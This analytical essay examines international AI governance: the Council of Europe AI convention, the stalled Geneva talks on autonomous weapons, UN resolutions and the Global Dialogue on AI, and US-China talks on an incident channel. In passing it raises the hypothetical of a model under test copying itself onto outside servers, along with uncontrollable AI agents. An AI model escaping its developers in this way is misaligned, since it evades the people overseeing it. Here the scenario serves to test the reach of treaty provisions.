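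The last row shows a duty to protect health that began in the articles and ended in the preamble, where the parties merely "encourage the consideration" of wider risks to health, the environment and employment. This is the reverse of what happened in 1948, when Belgium got the promise to prevent genocide moved from the preamble into the first article. For catastrophic risk, the loss of the health duty may be the most important deletion, since a duty to preserve public health would have applied directly to a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

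### The choice over private companies

Companies build the most capable AI models, so a treaty that covered only public bodies would miss most of the danger. The chair's drafts applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By December 2023 governments were considering three approaches. The first would keep this full coverage. The second would apply the treaty to public authorities and have each party take "appropriate steps" on private entities. The third would cover everyone in principle but let parties address private risks "progressively".

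The final text combines parts of the last two. Under Article 3, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. The party must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time.

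According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the duty to address risks from private actors is binding but may not require new legislation, and "voluntary measures" can count. For example, if two parties each have a company developing a frontier model, one might pass a law requiring its company to assess and reduce risks to human rights, while the other relies on promises like those companies made in Seoul. The second government could not disclaim responsibility for companies, but it too could claim to comply if it could show that the promises really address the risks.

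The December draft does not name the governments behind each option. Press accounts identified the United States, which took part as an observer, as the leading advocate of leaving companies out. The public justification was more diplomatic. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the choice as necessary "because of the differences in legal systems around the world". Those differences better explain why parties might need different methods than why some could rely on voluntary ones. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

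### National security and defence

"Matters relating to national defence" are outside the treaty's scope. The drafters took these words from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence. The national security exception, by contrast, is optional. A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may do so.

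Three of the four options in the December draft limited the exception to "essential" national security interests, a word the final text omits. The same three options allowed the exception only "if" the state conducted the activities consistently with international law. The negotiators changed "if" to "with the understanding that", which reads more like a shared assumption than a condition. Human rights law binds the state under either wording, but under "if", a government that broke that law could also have lost the exception and breached the AI treaty.

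Under the explanatory report, the exception covers an activity only so far as that activity relates to national security. Ordinary police work generally stays within the treaty, as do systems with both security and civilian uses when they are intended for civilian use.

In July 2023, Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital-rights group, published a joint statement in which civil society groups argued that the treaty should not exempt AI systems for national defence or national security. ECNL, a non-profit law centre that represented international non-governmental organisations in the negotiating committee, summarises the same demands in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The statute made the request on defence very hard to grant. The request on national security was more realistic, since the chair's first two drafts had contained no general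 exception for it.

The groups also wanted the treaty to state rights and "not reformulate them as mere principles". The first draft gave people a right to human review of AI decisions affecting their rights, and a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. The final text requires "effective procedural guarantees" rather than a right to human review. Under it, each party "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified when they are dealing with a machine.

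The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, had representatives in the EU's delegation, but it warned in March 2024 that the draft was so general and declaratory that parties would apply it differently. The phrase "other appropriate measures" in Article 3 makes such differences more likely.

### Article 16 and the moratorium clause

Article 16 is the closest the treaty comes to a duty to prevent. Each party must adopt or maintain measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation" of risks from AI systems, by considering their impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate".

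The treaty lets governments choose the method. The first draft would have had every party adopt a methodology based on a common model in an appendix, though the appendix read only "Under development". The final treaty has no common model because, according to the explanatory report, the parties "are best placed to make relevant regulatory choices". Bolton made the same argument from decision-making sovereignty in 2005.

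Under the last paragraph of Article 16, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides what is incompatible, and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. The legal duty is to assess, so a government that considers a ban and rejects it has complied.

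The June 2022 draft, by contrast, would have required parties to ban certain kinds of social scoring, in which AI ratings of people determine their access to essential services. It would also have required them to make it possible to stop any AI system that posed an unacceptable risk, and to have procedures by which national authorities could ban its "design, development and application". The clause in the final treaty concerns only "certain uses". Article 22 lets parties give more protection than the treaty requires, so a government may still forbid a company to train a dangerous model, but this clause does not require it to consider doing so.

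### What the treaty requires about catastrophic risk

The parties accepted no duty specifically about catastrophic risk, but a reasonable lawyer could still find one by implication. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would violate their right to life, and human rights law requires states to protect life as well as respect it. A party that ignored a known danger of this kind would struggle to show that its measures took account of "severity and probability". This argument is strongest against a government that has done nothing and weak against one that has issued guidance and held a review.

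The treaty also does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a gap because developers first discover many dangerous capabilities at this stage.

If a model under test copies itself onto outside servers, the treaty arguably covers the testing, because the model could now affect people who never agreed to take part. The research exclusion also does not affect Article 25, under which the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about significant effects on human rights, including risks from research and the private sector. A government that learns of the escape therefore has a legal duty much like the fourth of the six invented provisions, but Article 25 does not list the incidents that count. The government could decide that notification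 was not appropriate, or treat the incident as a matter of national security and not apply the treaty at all.

The treaty also creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie many products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a similar gap in national rules. They examined provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. They argue that this matters because training establishes a model's dangerous capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. Rules about particular uses may therefore take effect only after someone has done harm.

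The treaty can cover general-purpose models, although it is not aimed at them. The definition in Article 2 is broad enough to include systems built on them, and the explanatory report lists "model building" among the activities covered. A party could carry out Article 16 by requiring tests of every frontier model on its territory. The EU's specific duties for general-purpose models come from its own AI Act. The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and its counts of provisions do not measure compliance.

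### Signatures, ratifications and supervision

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. The chair's drafts had required six ratifications, four of them from member states.

The treaty had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union, Irish Tech News reported. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

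Ratification has been slower. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, already lists Albania's signature but gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty was not yet in force in mid-June 2026, more than 21 months after it opened for signature.

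Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and companies. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not legally binding, though the explanatory report says parties are expected to consider them in good faith. The conference cannot inspect laboratories or penalise parties, and the treaty sets no timetable for its meetings.

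Each party must also set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is one of the treaty's firmer duties, and in practice a national regulator with those powers might matter more than the conference. Unlike the Genocide Convention, under which Bosnia sued at the International Court of Justice, the treaty gives no international court automatic jurisdiction. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

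### Can later protocols tighten it?

Defenders of the treaty can argue that loose duties were needed to bring in countries with very different laws, and that the parties can add stricter ones later. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, called it "a strong and balanced text". In the preamble, the parties recognise that further instruments may supplement the convention. The explanatory report states that governments with a looser approach to companies are expected to develop that approach over time, and it suggests making major changes through amending protocols, which are separate treaties attached to the original.

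The Council of Europe has used this method to ban a technology. In 1997 it opened the Oviedo Convention, on human rights and biomedicine, for signature. In January 1998 it opened a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The cloning of Dolly the sheep had just drawn attention to the danger, and with a framework in place, governments needed less than a year to produce a short, absolute rule.

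The precedent only partly supports the defenders. The Oviedo Convention already contained firm prohibitions, such as one on creating human embryos for research, so its parties had accepted bans before they negotiated the protocol. No large industry depended on human cloning, whereas some of the world's most valuable companies are competing to build more capable AI. A protocol also binds only the states that ratify it, and Britain and Germany never joined even the Oviedo Convention.

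Amending the AI treaty itself would be harder, since an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A protocol lets willing states go ahead without the others. For frontier models, however, the states that matter most are the United States, which has signed the treaty, and China, which can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

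## The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. Since 2014, governments have discussed one part of that subject in Geneva, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. This is the longest negotiation over whether a rule on AI and mass harm should be binding, and in November 2026 the participants postponed the decision for another two years.

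Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and most would kill only a few people at a time. The danger of mass harm arises because someone could launch many at once without a human approving each strike, and because the weapons might spread widely. Before the November meeting, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The United States, China and Russia all take part in the talks, and each can block any decision.

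### A convention that works by consensus

The governments meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that seeks to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 1995 laser protocol is a well-known example of banning a weapon before anyone had used it. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

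The parties follow a consensus rule, so they adopt a text only if no participating state objects. In 1948, a UN committee voted 37 to 3 for the undertaking to prevent genocide. Under the Geneva rule, any one of those three opponents could have kept that undertaking out of the convention. A state can also block a mandate or an agenda, and so prevent negotiations from starting. Delegations that want a result therefore tend to propose what the least willing government might accept. The advantage is that the states with the most advanced weapons have at least acquiesced to any text the parties do adopt.

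### From guiding principles to elements

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and also works by consensus. They asked the group only to meet for ten days and submit a report, according to the decision as reproduced by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2017). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

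By then governments were divided over legal form. In December 2021 an American official rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that governments' understandings and purposes differed so much that an attempt to negotiate a treaty was "likely to fail". It said the group should first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons, and could "responsibly develop" a treaty only on that foundation.

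In May 2023 the United States and six other countries proposed "draft articles" to clarify existing humanitarian law. They had compiled the articles from conclusions that the group had already endorsed, though the name suggests a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) records that the group adopted neither these nor any rival proposal. The group settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions.

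That November, the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by the United Nations (2025). Because this mandate left the instrument's nature open, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States accepted that the mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", but not that the instrument should be binding.

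The parties had hoped for a result before the end of 2025, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), still included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting.

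The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. This excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. States are to operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and, where feasible, make it possible to switch a weapon off. Other measures deal with bias in data and AI models, and with operators who trust a machine too much.

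Suppose an army sends a drone over a stretch of front line to find and destroy armoured vehicles. The operator does not know which vehicle it will hit or when, so the drone falls within the group's description. Under the elements, the army would limit the drone's flight time and search area. The same limits would apply if the army programmed it to target soldiers on foot, but the elements do not ban targeting people.

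The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, considers this inadequate. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC pointed out that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC wanted a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the group but was left out of the final text.

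Humanitarian law already binds states, whatever form the new instrument takes. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not launch an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Opponents of a treaty think these duties are enough. But these duties apply attack by attack, and someone has to judge the facts each time. A ban on a class of weapons would apply before any attack, and an inspector or a critic could point to the weapon itself as evidence of a violation.

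### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties review the convention every five years. Before the review conference of November 2026, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the experts' report "not the ceiling" but the floor. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

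On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a new protocol by a set deadline. They argued that delegations should deal with the remaining disagreements during the negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement and others submitted a paper calling for urgent work towards a binding instrument.

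The United States had submitted its own paper on 4 November, arguing that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with the American position of 2023, when the State Department presented a treaty as something the group might develop once it had clarified the existing law. By September 2026 the group had done at least part of that work, by consensus. The change of administration may explain the new position, but countries that had been told to clarify the law first could reasonably feel that the United States had changed its conditions.

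The table, based on the documents that 日本時事新聞 compared, shows how far apart the proposals were.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 days a year |
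| Adopted decision | An instrument, its legal nature left open | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They could not agree on the introductory part of the final declaration or carry out the formal review of the convention that they had come to conduct. The final document does not name the governments that objected. Russia's procedural objections complicated the negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, which cites Reuters. Stop Killer Robots complained that delegates had shut civil society and observers out of many discussions.

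Press accounts identify the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of the plan for binding rules. Khaama Press, also relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries were in favour. The parties agreed on a compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They endorsed the experts' elements and asked the group to turn them into an instrument, working by consensus over two years. The group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

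### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

The operative word in the compromise is "elaborate", according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", probably because its source was a French-language broadcaster and the French *élaborer* can be translated as either "elaborate" or "develop".

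When governments negotiate an instrument, they bargain over terms they expect to adopt. In a convention that makes its rules through protocols, a mandate to negotiate also strongly suggests that the result will be a treaty. Elaborating an instrument means working out its text, and a delegation can help write it without accepting that its government will ever adopt it.

Delegations cannot write an instrument by consensus without bargaining over it, so in practice the two activities overlap. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The Geneva group, by contrast, has been told only to write "an instrument", so the absence of the word "protocol" from its mandate matters more than the choice of verb.

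The group's successive mandates support this reading. By 2023 it already had the task of elaborating "possible measures", and that work produced non-binding conclusions. Its task became formulating "elements of an instrument" later that year and elaborating the instrument itself in 2026. Each mandate called for a more finished product than the last, but none specified a binding one. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that governments' positions were more nuanced than the debate's apparent choice between negotiating a binding instrument and not negotiating one. A text with an open legal status at least gives governments a reason to discuss what the rules should be.

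The 2011 Durban mandate for climate talks also left the legal status of the outcome open, and those talks produced a treaty, the Paris Agreement. There is less reason to expect a treaty from the Geneva mandate, because the United States, the largest military power, has said plainly that it wants a non-binding text.

### How the participants read the result

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. She told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews, and urged governments to start work on Monday. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed the agreement "to begin drafting an instrument", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

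During the conference, the ICRC appealed to governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Afterwards it regretted that they had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It referred to signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, a concern close to the Bletchley signatories' worry about loss of control. The ICRC still considered the large majority in favour of negotiations a strong signal.

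Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, another advocacy group, told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road". They were right that the seven states did not get what they asked for. But the expert group has moved from listing elements to writing an instrument, and it must now make a recommendation on legal status, which earlier mandates let it avoid.

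The opposing governments gave up little. The parties agreed to the ten days of meetings a year that the United States had requested, and the group may still recommend a non-binding text, which the United States also wanted. The Associated Press reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to develop them. This is a concern about decision-making sovereignty, like the one John Bolton raised in 2005 about the responsibility to protect.

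A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. It probably had several reasons to resist anyway. A widely ratified protocol would give critics a standard for judging American weapons, and could over time contribute to customary law. Allies that joined might also face legal difficulties when fighting alongside American forces. Keeping the word "protocol" out of the mandate avoids these problems earlier and more easily than refusing to ratify.

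### Why 163 votes did not settle it

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the compromise, the General Assembly's First Committee passed a draft resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The committee deals with disarmament, and all UN members can vote in it. The draft called on the parties to the weapons convention to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

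The vote could not settle the matter in Geneva, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are hortatory and the committee was urging a separate body to act. That body has its own members and decides by consensus, so one member's objection can block a measure that 163 governments support.

The figure also overstates support for a treaty. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", so a government could vote for it and still prefer a non-binding text. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the experts' text. The counts suggest that fewer states agree as the question becomes more specific, but they do not measure a decline because they come from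 different dates and from bodies of different sizes.

In 2028 the group must again adopt its report by consensus, so one government can block a recommendation for a protocol. Brazil or Austria could also block a recommendation for a non-binding text. All governments have the same formal power, but if nobody yields there will be no instrument, which suits the opponents of new rules better than it suits the supporters.

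### The American alternative of 2023

While the United States resisted a treaty in Geneva, it was promoting a non-binding text elsewhere. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on the responsible military use of AI, where the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the declaration contained twelve sets of "best practices that the endorsing States believe should be implemented". These include rigorous testing, steps to avoid unintended consequences, and use consistent with a state's existing legal obligations.

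The phrase is doubly hortatory because it uses "should" and presents even that as only what the endorsing states "believe". The declaration also drew on policies the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted, including five ethical principles the Pentagon published in 2020. It therefore added little to what the United States had already decided to do, much as the Council of Europe's treaty lets a government "maintain" its existing measures.

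The declaration was deliberately non-binding, which gave armed forces flexibility and supported the American position that existing law is adequate. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, described the approach as "responsible speed". A Stop Killer Robots official called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine the effort to write a treaty.

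The accusation is plausible, since a government can cite a declaration as evidence that it is already dealing with the problem. But the declaration also covers military uses of AI in intelligence, logistics, surveillance and advice to commanders, which the Geneva talks do not reach because the convention deals only with weapons. A faulty intelligence system could lead officers to bomb a hospital even though a human gave every order, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would not apply.

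No government had publicly endorsed the declaration by October 2023, though dozens did so later. At the same summit, 57 government representatives, including China's, had agreed on a looser text, a "call to action" that "invite[d]" states to develop national frameworks. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the call, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The United States and China have since reached a separate understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

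### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a binding treaty can also leave the consensus forum. Willing states did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, negotiating treaties at their own conferences. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear weapons ban used the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had identified the Assembly as a possible forum if the Geneva talks failed.

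States that negotiate outside a blocked forum can write a firm prohibition because they do not need the agreement of governments that oppose it, but those governments usually stay out of the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

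Their absence can also weaken the commitment of the states that did join. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat they see from Russia, which was never bound by it. Japan's government made a similar argument in 2024, when it called for effective rules instead of legally binding ones and stressed that countries with advanced technology must take part. 日本時事新聞 notes that if Japan joined a protocol without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not.

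A treaty can still influence states outside it by making a weapon disreputable. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it has hardly used them since 1991. That influence has limits, since the United States agreed in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine.

A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states might be worth its drawbacks. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said in September 2026 that these technologies were becoming more accessible and would affect more than a few advanced states. If he is right, a treaty with a hundred parties would bind many of the armies likely to buy such weapons, even without the biggest producers. A treaty on frontier AI models would gain much less from wide membership. A hundred countries could ban dangerous training runs, but if the United States and China stayed out, most of the companies able to do them could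 continue.

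## United Nations resolutions on AI and the talks between the United States and China

The United Nations General Assembly, where every member state can vote, has adopted several texts on AI since March 2024. These texts are long, public and almost entirely hortatory. Over the same period, the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, have also discussed AI with each other. The two governments have published only a few sentences about these talks, and they give different accounts of what their presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

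### Three texts in the General Assembly

The United States drafted resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. In the operative text, the Assembly "resolves" to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and "encourages" members to develop rules for them. In the strongest passage, it "calls upon" states to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

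A government that kept using such a system might well violate a human rights treaty, but it would not violate the resolution, because "calls upon" is hortatory. The Assembly also limited the resolution to non-military AI and encouraged safeguards in line with each country's priorities and circumstances. The resolution is mainly about using AI for economic development. China sponsored a companion resolution that July on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it with American support.

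Governments used a firmer verb in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. They "commit" to establish a scientific panel on AI and to initiate a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. This promise is specific enough to check, but it only covers setting up two forums.

A dispute over sovereignty nearly delayed the whole package. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia's objection was about territorial jurisdiction, and the UN Charter already contains much the same rule.

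The Assembly kept the promise in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which set up both bodies. Its resolutions do have legal effect inside the UN's own organisation, so the panel exists because the Assembly decided that it should. The Assembly also restricted what the panel may do:

- Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- They synthesise existing research, so they depend largely on what companies, institutes and academics choose to publish.
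- They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- They deal only with non-military AI.

The panel could report that a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, but it could not tell governments to forbid the model. Its mandate does not cover AI in missile-warning networks.

The Dialogue's purpose is just as modest, and participants do not have to negotiate or adopt anything. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes a statement of purpose whose main verbs are "discuss", "share" and "facilitate". Participants discuss cooperation, share what has worked for them and facilitate open debate on AI governance. The stated aim is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

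The American government opposed even this by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI less than two years earlier, under a different president.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

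The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by calling for far-reaching, worldwide controls on AI, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The meeting's main written product was a summary by its two co-chairs, which records the discussion but does not commit the governments that attended. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence". The first two were that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. CADE lists the protection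 of children and human rights among the recurring themes.

Civil society groups had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request that the summary include "red lines", such as prohibitions on lethal-force AI and on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They based this request on the 2024 resolution. That is a fair use of a hortatory text, but the Assembly had not endorsed anything so specific.

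At the meeting, the scientific panel also presented a preliminary report, and Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI, a network for building capacity and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). None of these four initiatives is aimed at catastrophic risk.

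That probably reflects what governments wanted. In the consultations before the Dialogue, they ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That order is reasonable for a government with few computers and no frontier developer, but it makes a process with 163 delegations unlikely to press the two countries where most of the danger originates.

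Participants in the discussion that Brookings summarises disagreed about how much the meeting had achieved. Several thought the panel's report had taken the UN beyond development into safety and security, and some saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the subject. Others found the meeting's discussions abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents with openly released models.

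The Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first US-China understanding on AI and mass harm when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said afterwards that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

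This is weak by the standards of a treaty, because the two leaders affirmed a need without promising any action. A computer could still advise or mislead the person who decides. But the statement is about a specific subject and appears in both governments' official accounts, so an American diplomat who quotes it can expect China to recognise it.

Little followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the Straits Times article *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led on AI for the United States, talked of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

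Before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent said the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The term suggests that each side would be expected to tell the other when something goes wrong.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese governments' official statements, which nearly match. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council kept "AI". The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

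The two texts were issued separately but have almost the same content. A lawyer could cite them as evidence that the governments agreed to set up a channel. Neither text requires a government to send a warning through the channel, defines an incident, or sets a deadline for reporting one. A government that learned that a model had copied itself onto outside servers could therefore say nothing without contradicting either text.

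On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as one the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

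The planned agenda is more promising than the wording. Bessent has said later talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These are close to the two severe risks that ministers described in their 2024 Seoul statement, which China did not join.

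### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting does not appear to have produced a joint text on AI.

The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration", which the three governments published in similar versions. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, describes four points: nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the other detailed accounts of the declaration do not mention this, and Gulf News may have been summarising the talks more generally. The three governments could therefore agree on a written text at short notice, and apparently chose not to for AI.

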